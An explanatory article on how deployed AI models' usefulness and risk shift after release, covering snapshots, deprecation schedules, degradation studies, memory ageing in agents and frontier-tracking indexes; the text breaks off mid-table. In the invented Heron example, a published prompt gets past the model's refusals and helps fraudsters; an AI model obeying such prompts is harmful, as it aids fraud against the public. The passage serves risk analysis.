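# How the usefulness and risk of an AI model change after release, and how developers track them

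## What can change after a model is released

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing, translating, programming or answering questions. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train these models on large amounts of data and test each one before releasing it. The tests measure the model at one moment, but people may then use it for a year or two, and its usefulness and risks can increase or decrease in that time.

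A model's usefulness and risk can change after release even though the model is usually the same file throughout. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes each weight as the strength of one connection in a network loosely inspired by the brain. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, but these adjustments stop when training ends. Answering questions doesn't alter the weights, so a copy made in January is still identical in December.

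A model's usefulness and danger depend on its file together with the software around it, the people who use it and the alternatives they have. Both can therefore change while the file stays the same, just as a padlock protects less once somebody posts a video showing how to open it with a strip of tin, and sells less once a better one costs the same.

### Snapshots, product names and the software around a model

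A snapshot is one dated, fixed version of a model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises customers that each model ID refers to a single snapshot and that a changed model gets a new ID. Older IDs include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Newer IDs have no date but still refer to a single snapshot. The missing date leads some customers to think these IDs point to the latest version, which Anthropic calls a common misconception.

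Some model names point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and the company's *Changelog* shows that it switched to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Google offers similar names for its Gemini models, which switch automatically to each new stable version. Someone who uses one of these names and complains that the model has got worse may therefore be comparing two different sets of weights.

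Even a fixed snapshot of a model reaches people as part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Scaffolding is the part of such a system that turns a model's outputs into actions. It consists of the system's tools, memory, standing instructions and the loop that controls them. The model only produces text. If that text contains a request for a web search, the scaffolding runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Better scaffolding can therefore make a system more useful without any change to the model's weights.

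Anthropic also warns that the systems that serve a model can change while its weights stay the same. It lists the router that directs requests, the classifiers that look for unsafe content and the logic that picks each next word from the likely candidates. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor. OpenAI, however, fixed a more serious bug on September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The bug was in image encoding and had degraded both models' understanding of images. OpenAI kept the models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

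### How a model reaches its users

Most people use a model through an app, where the developer chooses the snapshot and can replace it overnight. Businesses more often use a paid programming interface, or API, that lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. They can usually choose the snapshot, but the developer still runs it and can filter inputs and outputs or cut off a customer. An open-weight model, by contrast, is a file that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

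*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. The company also cannot see what people do with their copies. A skilled team can remove the safeguards that limit misuse and publish the altered version for people who could not have removed them themselves. If the company releases a repaired version, it helps only those who choose to install it.

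*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding when a released model proves dangerous, leaves out open models because its authors consider the proposed restrictions largely unenforceable there. Developers' lack of control over open models also benefits users, because nobody else can withdraw or quietly alter a file on their own disk.

### From release to retirement

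Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but the company has advised customers to move to a replacement. A retired model no longer works. OpenAI uses three stages (active, deprecated and shutdown). In both schemes, deprecation gives customers notice before the model is withdrawn. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI says it gives at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews.

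A model can be retired little more than a year after release. Claude Sonnet 4.5's snapshot is dated September 29, 2025. Anthropic gave notice on September 30, 2026, and scheduled the model's retirement for November 30, fourteen months after the snapshot date. This is normal for Anthropic, which says it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. Other models last longer. OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o is scheduled to shut down on January 14, 2027, about 29 months later.

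A model can be retired while it still works well. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that customers lose models they value and researchers can no longer use them for comparisons. Limited computing capacity can also put a model into a stage that has no official name. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said they were "not deprecated".

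Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so retiring a model does not mean deleting it. A retirement date may also apply on only one platform, because Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude models, set their own schedules.

In *Scrapyard AI*, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) look for value in models that the industry has passed over. They use "deprecated" more loosely, for models that "remain technically capable" but no longer get commercial priority. For an art project, they had Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, describe satellite images of mines. They report that, with some simple preparation of the images, it told mines from towns as well as much more powerful models did. This result is self-reported and covers one narrow task, but it illustrates how a model can still be useful after losing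 its place in the market.

### What value and risk mean

A model's value to users is the worth of the work it does for them, minus the price and the time they spend checking that work. Its value to the developer is the revenue it earns minus the cost of running it. One can rise while the other falls. On July 30, 2026, three weeks after release, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent. Users got the same answers for a fifth of the price, but OpenAI would have needed five times the use to bring in the same revenue.

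For risk, Bengio and colleagues use a standard definition: "The combination of the probability and severity of a harm." The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

expected harm = (probability of harm 1 × its severity) + (probability of harm 2 × its severity) + …

A 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $50 million gives an expected harm of $500,000 a year, and so does a 1 in 10 chance of losing $5 million. Many people would worry more about the rarer, larger loss, but a single figure for expected harm doesn't show the difference.

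Both value and risk can be measured in absolute terms or relative to alternatives. A score of 70 per cent on a fixed test is an absolute measure. The model's distance from the frontier, the best capability available from any model on that date, is a relative measure, and it can grow even if the score stays the same. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model being available. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds beyond what people could do with existing alternatives.

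Researchers can estimate part of a model's marginal risk with an uplift study that compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, for example with only an internet search. The result depends on when the comparison is made, because a model that adds a great deal to an internet search one year may add almost nothing to the free models available a year later.

### Four sources of change

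The developer may change the deployed system by adding a tool, tightening a filter, raising a usage limit or introducing a bug. Such changes can raise or lower usefulness and risk together, because features that help honest users often help dishonest users too.

**The world in which people use it.** A model trained before a change in the law will keep explaining the old law unless someone supplies the new one. Tse and colleagues judge a model's risk by the setting in which it runs, the people or faults that might cause harm, the capability it provides, and society's ability to withstand the damage. Only capability is a property of the model, so the risk can change while the software stays the same, as when a hospital starts to rely on a chatbot.

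**The competing models** can change, and some of them come from the same developer. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $20 per million of output. A month later it released GPT-6 Sol at half those prices. Other competitors are models that anyone can download, which by late 2025 were less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Once a free model can do the same things as an older model, the older model adds less danger of its own.

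After a model is released, people learn to do more with it. Users find better instructions, build new scaffolding and work out how to get past refusals. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected some risks to come from such methods, which did not exist when the developer ran its tests, and others to come from dangers the tests had missed.

| Source of change | Everyday example | Usual effect on value | Usual effect on risk |
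|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed system | A developer tightens a chatbot's filter, and it refuses more questions about medicines | Falls for people with honest questions | Falls |
| The world in which people use it | A country changes its tax rules, and the chatbot still explains the old ones | Falls | Rises, because people act on wrong answers |
| The competing models | Another company offers a better model at half the price | Falls, most visibly in sales | Absolute risk may change little; marginal risk falls |
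| What people know how to do with it | A user posts instructions that make the model much better at finding faults in software | Rises | Rises, because attackers can read them too |

Real cases often have more than one source. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of requests its customers may send each hour. Users had already built programs that let the model work through long tasks by itself, but these kept hitting the limit and stopping. With the higher limit the programs run properly, start-ups sell them to the public, and political groups use them to destabilise a small country. This outcome required both a change to the system, the higher limit, and programs that came from what users had learned. The company then restores the old limit for most customers, which it can do only because the model still runs on the company's own computers.

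### One model over eighteen months

Heron is an invented model that a company sells through an API, and its weights never change. For simplicity, this example treats fraud as the only harm. Absolute risk is the expected monthly loss from fraud committed with Heron. Marginal risk is that loss minus the loss the same criminals would cause with the next best tool.

| | Release | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
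|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed programming test | 70% | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Monthly sales | $10m | $30m | $18m | $6m |
| Absolute risk, per month | $1.0m | $1.5m | $3.0m | $3.2m |
| Loss the same criminals would cause without Heron | $0.4m | $0.5m | $1.2m | $3.1m |
| Marginal risk, per month | $0.6m | $1.0m | $1.8m | $0.1m |

In the first six months, an office software maker builds Heron into a popular product and sales triple. Some criminals also discover it. The test score stays the same because nobody has changed how the model runs.

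Then a programmer publishes free scaffolding that lets Heron run its own code and correct the errors, which raises its score to 78 per cent. Someone else posts a prompt that gets past Heron's refusals. The scaffolding and the prompt both help the fraudsters. Meanwhile, honest customers are leaving for a rival that scores 88 per cent at the same price, but the fraudsters stay because the rival has stricter safeguards. At month 12, Heron's sales are falling, while its score and both kinds of risk have risen.

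In the final six months, another company releases a downloadable model as capable as Heron. The fraudsters have a working set-up and little reason to switch, so absolute risk rises slightly to its highest point. If they had switched anyway, absolute risk would have fallen along with sales. Marginal risk falls sharply in either case because the fraudsters now have a free substitute. Withdrawing Heron at month 12 would have prevented $1.8 million of fraud a month, compared with $0.1 million a month at month 18.

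## When a deployed model starts to perform worse

A deployed system degrades when it gets worse at the work people give it. Many real systems do, although the invented model Heron never scored lower on its programming test than it did at release. A spam filter from 2020 has degraded if it misses a larger share of spam now than it did then, even if it still catches all the spam from 2020. A system doesn't degrade when a rival releases a better model, because it still does its own work as well as before.

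Degradation has six main causes, and only a developer's update can involve new weights.

| Cause | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing inputs | The cases people send to the model | A hospital starts to treat older patients than those in the training data |
| Changing answers | The right answer for the same input | A flight that used to leave on time now usually leaves late |
| Ageing knowledge | Facts the model learned in training | A chatbot names last year's prime minister |
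| Developer updates | The weights or the scaffolding | A new version stops showing its working |
| Serving faults | The computers and software that run the model | A router sends requests to the wrong servers |
| Accumulated memory | The notes an agent keeps about its user | An assistant confuses the user's bank with a friend's |

### Predictive models that age

Most measurements of degradation come from small models that predict one thing, such as a delay or an illness. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the right answers concept drift. The two often occur together. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives medical examples of both. Covariate shift occurs when hospitals adopt a new system of diagnostic codes, so the same illness looks different in the records. Concept drift occurs when a pandemic changes what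 puts people at risk of suicide.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how common such losses are. They took four standard types of model: linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. They paired each with 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They chose data without sudden jumps, and every model predicted well at the start.

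The researchers then simulated thousands of deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from some later date. They compared the errors like this:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at training

A result of 1 means no change, and a result of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91 per cent of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. They don't state how far the error had to rise for a pair to count, so this figure doesn't measure how severe the degradation was. Some pairs hardly changed for years, while others failed abruptly. On the same weather data, the linear model stayed accurate but the neural network began to fail after about a year.

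A fixed model of this kind gives the same output for the same input, so its average error can only rise if the inputs or the right answers have changed, however subtly. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data and that its true causes lie in the models. Their results do support the narrower claim that nobody can tell from the data alone which model will fail.

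Vela and colleagues tested no language models, so the 91 per cent is not an estimate of how many chatbots get worse. Each of their models learned to predict a single number from one year of records, whereas a large language model learns from a huge variety of text and often gets up-to-date information in the user's request.

### Two ways to measure ageing

Comparing a model's errors in two different years can mislead, because the later year may be harder for any model to predict, as a turbulent year can be for stock prices. A fairer method compares an old model with a newly trained one on the same test data.

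*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) uses this method for its temporal degradation score, which is the average drop in performance per unit of time between the training data and the test data. For test data from 2018, for example, the researchers train one model on each year's data, using about the same amount each time, and score all of the models on the 2018 test. They then subtract the score of the model trained on 2018 data from every other score.

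| Year of training data | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 2018 test | 69 | 76 | 80 | 74 | 71 |
| Difference from the 2018 model | −11 | −4 | 0 | −6 | −9 |
| Difference with the sign flipped for later years | −11 | −4 | 0 | +6 | +9 |

In these invented figures, scores peak in 2018, so a straight line would fit them badly. Flipping the sign for later years turns the peak into a slope. The best-fitting line through the bottom row rises by 5 points a year, which is the temporal degradation score for 2018. The researchers repeat this for other test periods and average the results.

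They applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they trained further for eight narrow tasks. They measured accuracy on most tasks with F1, a score they report on a scale up to 100. Scores for guessing a politician's party from a tweet fell by 7.72 points per period, but scores for guessing the star rating of a Yelp review fell by only 0.26. Over five years, the loss reached 40 points for the tweets and about 1 point for the reviews. Politics had changed far more than restaurant reviews. In 2015, Republican tweets in the data outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the reverse was true.

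The ageing effect, which Xiong and colleagues use, expresses the loss as a share of what a fresh model achieves. Their models predict from hospital records which patients are at risk of a suicide attempt within a year. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to attempt suicide than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so only the part above 0.50 is useful:

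ageing effect = (AUC of fresh model − AUC of old model) ÷ (AUC of fresh model − 0.50)

Suppose a fresh model has an AUC of 0.80 and a three-year-old model has 0.74 on the same patients. The ageing effect is (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 20 per cent, which means the old model has lost a fifth of the fresh model's advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.50). Dividing by 0.80 instead would give 7.5 per cent and make the loss look small.

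Xiong and colleagues averaged this figure over many years of records from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Models trained on all the data available at the time lost 5.14 per cent after two years and 12.1 per cent after eight. Models trained on a single year's data lost more than 17 per cent after eight years. Their method, which prepares a model for plausible future changes, cut the losses to 2.57 per cent after two years and 7.65 per cent after eight.

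The ageing effect is only useful alongside a model's accuracy, because a model that starts out only slightly better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. A more cautious method called maximin lost 5.16 per cent after eight years, the least of all the methods, but its models were also the least accurate when new.

Both measures need a fresh model for comparison. Training a new risk model for a hospital takes few resources, but the developer of a large language model would have to repeat the whole training with newer text and keep everything else the same. Developers instead release successors that differ in many other ways, so comparing an old model with its successor would mix the effects of ageing with those of general progress.

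Some of a language model's knowledge becomes outdated because its training text stops at a certain date. A two-year-old model may be wrong about who runs a country, but it is no less accurate about the boiling point of water. A web search can supply newer facts if the system runs one when it's needed.

### The dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many people were convinced that GPT-4, then the best model in ChatGPT, had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this. They gave the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5.

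In one test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were instructed to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, which is close to guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its working, using 638 characters on average. The June version did not follow the instruction. It answered only yes or no, and classified almost every number as not prime. GPT-4 also made more formatting mistakes in code, but got better at questions that require combining several facts.

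In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence that it had lost capabilities. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. They say that models get their capabilities from a first stage of training that is too expensive to repeat. Developers regularly adjust behaviour afterwards with cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out capabilities or suppress them.

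In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the study's first version had used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". They judged both versions equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. The fall from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent comes from this improved test, so it can't be due to testing only primes. But they chose their composites differently from Narayanan and Kapoor, who used numbers with no factor below 30, so that the last digit couldn't show that a number was composite. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are divisible by 2 or 5. Somebody who called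 every number prime unless it ended in 5 or an even digit would score about 84 per cent on their test, the same as the March version of GPT-4.

The score is consistent with such a shortcut but doesn't prove that GPT-4 used one. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March answers by hand and thought the logic was mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in an answer about 19,997, the model listed every possible factor and then answered that the number was prime without showing any division. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4 lost the ability to test whether a number is prime, partly because it may never have had it.

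The distinction makes little difference to people who relied on the old behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, because a program can break when a model starts to answer differently. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*: "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving." GPT-4 had become worse for anyone whose software needed step-by-step answers, even if a new prompt could have restored those answers.

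Random variation doesn't explain the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' figures of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent for how often a single version gave different answers to the same question. By contrast, GPT-4 changed 67.6 per cent of its answers on a second mathematics test between March and June.

Updates can raise scores as well as lower them. *ChatLog* (Tu et al., 2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers month by month. ChatGPT's reading comprehension score fell from 58.07 per cent in March 2023 to 48.20 per cent in April. Its score for recognising emotions rose from 24.90 per cent in June to 28.88 per cent in July, then fell to 25.10 per cent in September.

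### Faults and withdrawn changes

Choosing a fixed snapshot protects a customer from new weights but not from faults in the computers that run the model. In August and September 2025, three such faults overlapped at Anthropic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and a report by InfoQ (2025) describe what happened:

- A router sent some requests to servers meant for conversations of a different length. In the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
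- On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration that corrupted some of the text from Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The problem lasted until August 28 for the Opus models and September 2 for Sonnet.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, disrupted how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose its next word. This lasted almost two weeks.

The first fault affected some people much more than others. Once the router had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send the same person's follow-up requests there too, so one customer could keep getting bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic says the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause.

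In spring 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse because of three separate changes to its scaffolding, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

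One of the changes, described in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), was meant to make sessions resume faster after they had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by April 20.

According to Anthropic, customers who used the models directly through the API didn't have these problems. If so, the weights can't have been the cause. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation, but the company had little to gain from admitting the faults. Both cases weaken a popular explanation from 2023, that users who complain have only started to notice a model's limits, because some of the complaints in 2025 and 2026 were about real faults that took weeks to fix.

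### Agents with a failing memory

The Claude Code bug damaged an agent's memory, but ordinary use can also make a memory less reliable. Many agents keep notes between conversations because the model itself doesn't remember earlier ones. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a test of how these memories fail while the model's weights don't change. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms of failure.

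| Mechanism | Example | How Zhu and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The agent shortens its notes and drops the name of the user's nutritionist | Share of facts missing from the memory at the end |
| Interference | The user's library card number is still in the memory, among a dozen belonging to other people | Fall in accuracy, counting only facts that are still in the memory |
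| Revision | The user has moved to a new office, but the agent gives the old one | Share of changed facts for which the agent gives an out-of-date answer |
| Maintenance | A different model takes over the notes and deletes some of them | Extra facts lost, compared with an identical run without the new model |

The researchers generate a history of 50 conversations between a user and an assistant, about 122,000 tokens long. They plant facts about the user in the first eight conversations and add similar facts about other people later. At ten points from the eighth conversation to the fiftieth, they ask the agent the same questions about those facts. A strong model given the whole history answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly, so nearly all of them can be answered from the history.

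Zhu and colleagues locate a failure by replacing parts of the memory system with perfect substitutes. First they replace the search, so that the agent sees everything relevant in its notes. Then they replace the notes too, and show the agent the relevant passages from the original conversations. Suppose accuracy is 60 per cent normally, 75 per cent with the perfect search and 98 per cent with the original passages. Bad searching then accounts for 15 points of the loss and bad note-taking for 23. The remaining 2 points are mistakes the model makes even when it has the right evidence.

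In one case, the user's budgeting app worked with ZephyrBank and a friend's app worked with StarlingBank. When the researchers asked about the user's bank, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank, but they needed two different repairs. Three got it right with the perfect search, so they had stored the fact but not used it properly. The other three needed the original conversation because their notes had lost the fact or its connection to the user's app.

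The next table shows the losses for five of the ten memory systems. In each, the model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every conversation and searches them (Naive RAG) | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| Extracts facts and searches them (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Lets the model edit its own notebook (Self-managed) | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
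| Rewrites one summary after each conversation (Summarize) | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| Keeps the latest conversation and summarises the rest (Consolidating) | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

No system is best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues stress, but SimpleMem comes close. The notebook does even better with Claude Haiku 5.5, which lost 1 per cent of facts to compression, 3 per cent to interference, 4 per cent to revision and none to maintenance. Severe ageing is therefore avoidable, at least over 50 conversations.

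Upgrading a model doesn't fix errors that come from other parts of the system. When the prompt included the whole history, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the planted facts fell from 93 to 8 per cent between the eighth and fiftieth conversations, while GPT-6 Luna's fell from 100 to 94 per cent. With Naive RAG, which gives the model only the passages a search finds, GPT-6 Luna did little better than the older model. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 62 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 95 to 58 per cent. The search had often failed to find the right passage, so the model didn't have the fact it needed.

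Replacing a model with a newer one can make performance worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts that survived to the end was 64 percentage points lower than if Haiku 4.5 had continued. But the maintenance results vary widely between histories. For the Summarize system in the table, the average loss was 24 points with a standard deviation of 50, so the swap helped in some histories.

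An agent can get some questions wrong even when it has all the information it needs. In a longer test by Zhu and colleagues, some facts changed 30 times. With the full history in the prompt, GPT-6 Luna gave the current value 83 per cent of the time, but correctly said how many values there had been only 6 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that an agent should keep such totals in a structured record and update them as it goes, instead of working them out from old conversations.

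These numbers may not match what users experience. The histories are artificial, and the shorter ones pack the conflicting details of 200 conversations into 50, so accuracy might decline more slowly with real histories. But direct questions make the agent's job easier. Accuracy fell when the researchers asked for an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of asking who the nutritionist was. Most of the failed emails still looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing name.

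## How fast newer models overtake an unchanged one

A model becomes obsolete when it loses value because better or cheaper models exist, even if it works as well as it always did. Suppose an insurer pays for a model that sorts 95 out of every 100 customer letters correctly. A year later the model is just as accurate, on new letters as well as old ones, but a rival sorts 98 correctly and costs half as much, so the insurer switches.

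Degradation and obsolescence can look the same in a developer's sales figures, but they call for different responses. If the model had started to sort only 85 letters correctly, the developer could look for a fault or retrain it. An obsolete model has no fault to repair, so the developer has to cut the price, add features or release a successor. Developers can identify obsolescence only by comparing the model with others, which requires a scale on which both old and new models have a score.

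### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test, or benchmark, covers too narrow a range of ability to serve as a scale for comparing models released years apart. A 2023 model may score almost zero on a test written for 2026 models, while 2026 models may all get nearly full marks on a test from 2023. Many models have also taken only some of the tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

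Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The constant e is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

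| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Benchmarks shared by several models make it possible to put all the results on one scale. If an old model was tested on benchmarks A and B and a new one on B and C, their results on B show how far apart the models are, and their results on A and C then show how much harder C is than A. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included, because scores near 0 or 100 are poor measures of its capability.

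Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two scores fix the scale for all the others. The zero point is arbitrary, as in Celsius, so a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130, but the difference between two scores is meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is how long a task a model can complete.

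The index gives a simple measure of how far behind a model is:

distance from the frontier = highest ECI of any model − the model's own ECI

GPT-5 had the highest score when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with a score of 161.3, 11.3 points ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by definition, so the whole gap comes from other models. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 11.3 points is about ten months of progress.

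These figures are less precise than they look. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the index. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a score of 152.6 in one table and 153.4 in a later one. Developers can train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which inflates their scores. A single score also doesn't show whether a model is stronger in some subjects than others. Epoch AI describes a model with a general ECI of 155 that does as well at mathematics as a typical model at 160.

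### How long a model keeps the lead

GPT-4 held the highest ECI for almost a year. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, the leading model changed 17 times. Epoch AI found that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The table shows the six longest periods in the lead, and its last column is calculated from the release dates.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top | Overtaken by |
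|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 17, 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 12, 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 20, 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 10, 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

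In three of the six cases, a newer OpenAI model overtook an older one, so a short time in the lead doesn't always mean that a competitor has overtaken the developer.

A new leader isn't always noticeably better than the model it replaces, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the top ECI score as a change of leader, even one much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by half a point. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 missed the lead by 0.3 points, so a small recalculation of the scores could have produced an eighteenth change. Epoch AI says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

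At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 2 points in seven weeks. Few customers would notice that difference in everyday work. The gap in points is therefore a better guide to when an older model has fallen clearly behind than the seven-week median, which measures how often a new model takes a narrow lead.

### How soon a free model catches up

Open-weight models matter to the makers of closed ones because customers can run them without paying the original developer for access. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better.

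This test is generous to the open models because it counted one as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of recalculations of the index. Epoch AI ran many of these recalculations, using random samples of the benchmark scores. If the open model's main score had to beat the older leader's, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, and dividing that by 14 points a year gives about seven months.

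The measured lag also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. On that index, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 and GPT-5.4 scores 156.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 seven months before GLM-5.2 appeared, so GLM-5.2 is about twice as far behind on the ECI.

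The real gap may be larger than either index suggests. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, and some companies don't release their most capable closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap if the companies that run open models for testers run them badly.

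Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and about 7 points. Its newest results, in *Open-weight models*, show a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (published in September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (published in October). A downloadable model of similar ability can therefore be expected roughly four to seven months after the release of a leading closed model, though it may still need expensive hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

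### The falling price of the same ability

An unchanged model can also become obsolete because other models do the same work for less. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price per token for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, though the fall was faster for some tasks than for others. A tenfold fall over 23 months means that the price halved about every seven months, so a model whose price stayed the same for a year would cost more than three times the going rate.

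Customers want finished work, however, and the price of a token is only part of what that costs:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The following figures are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
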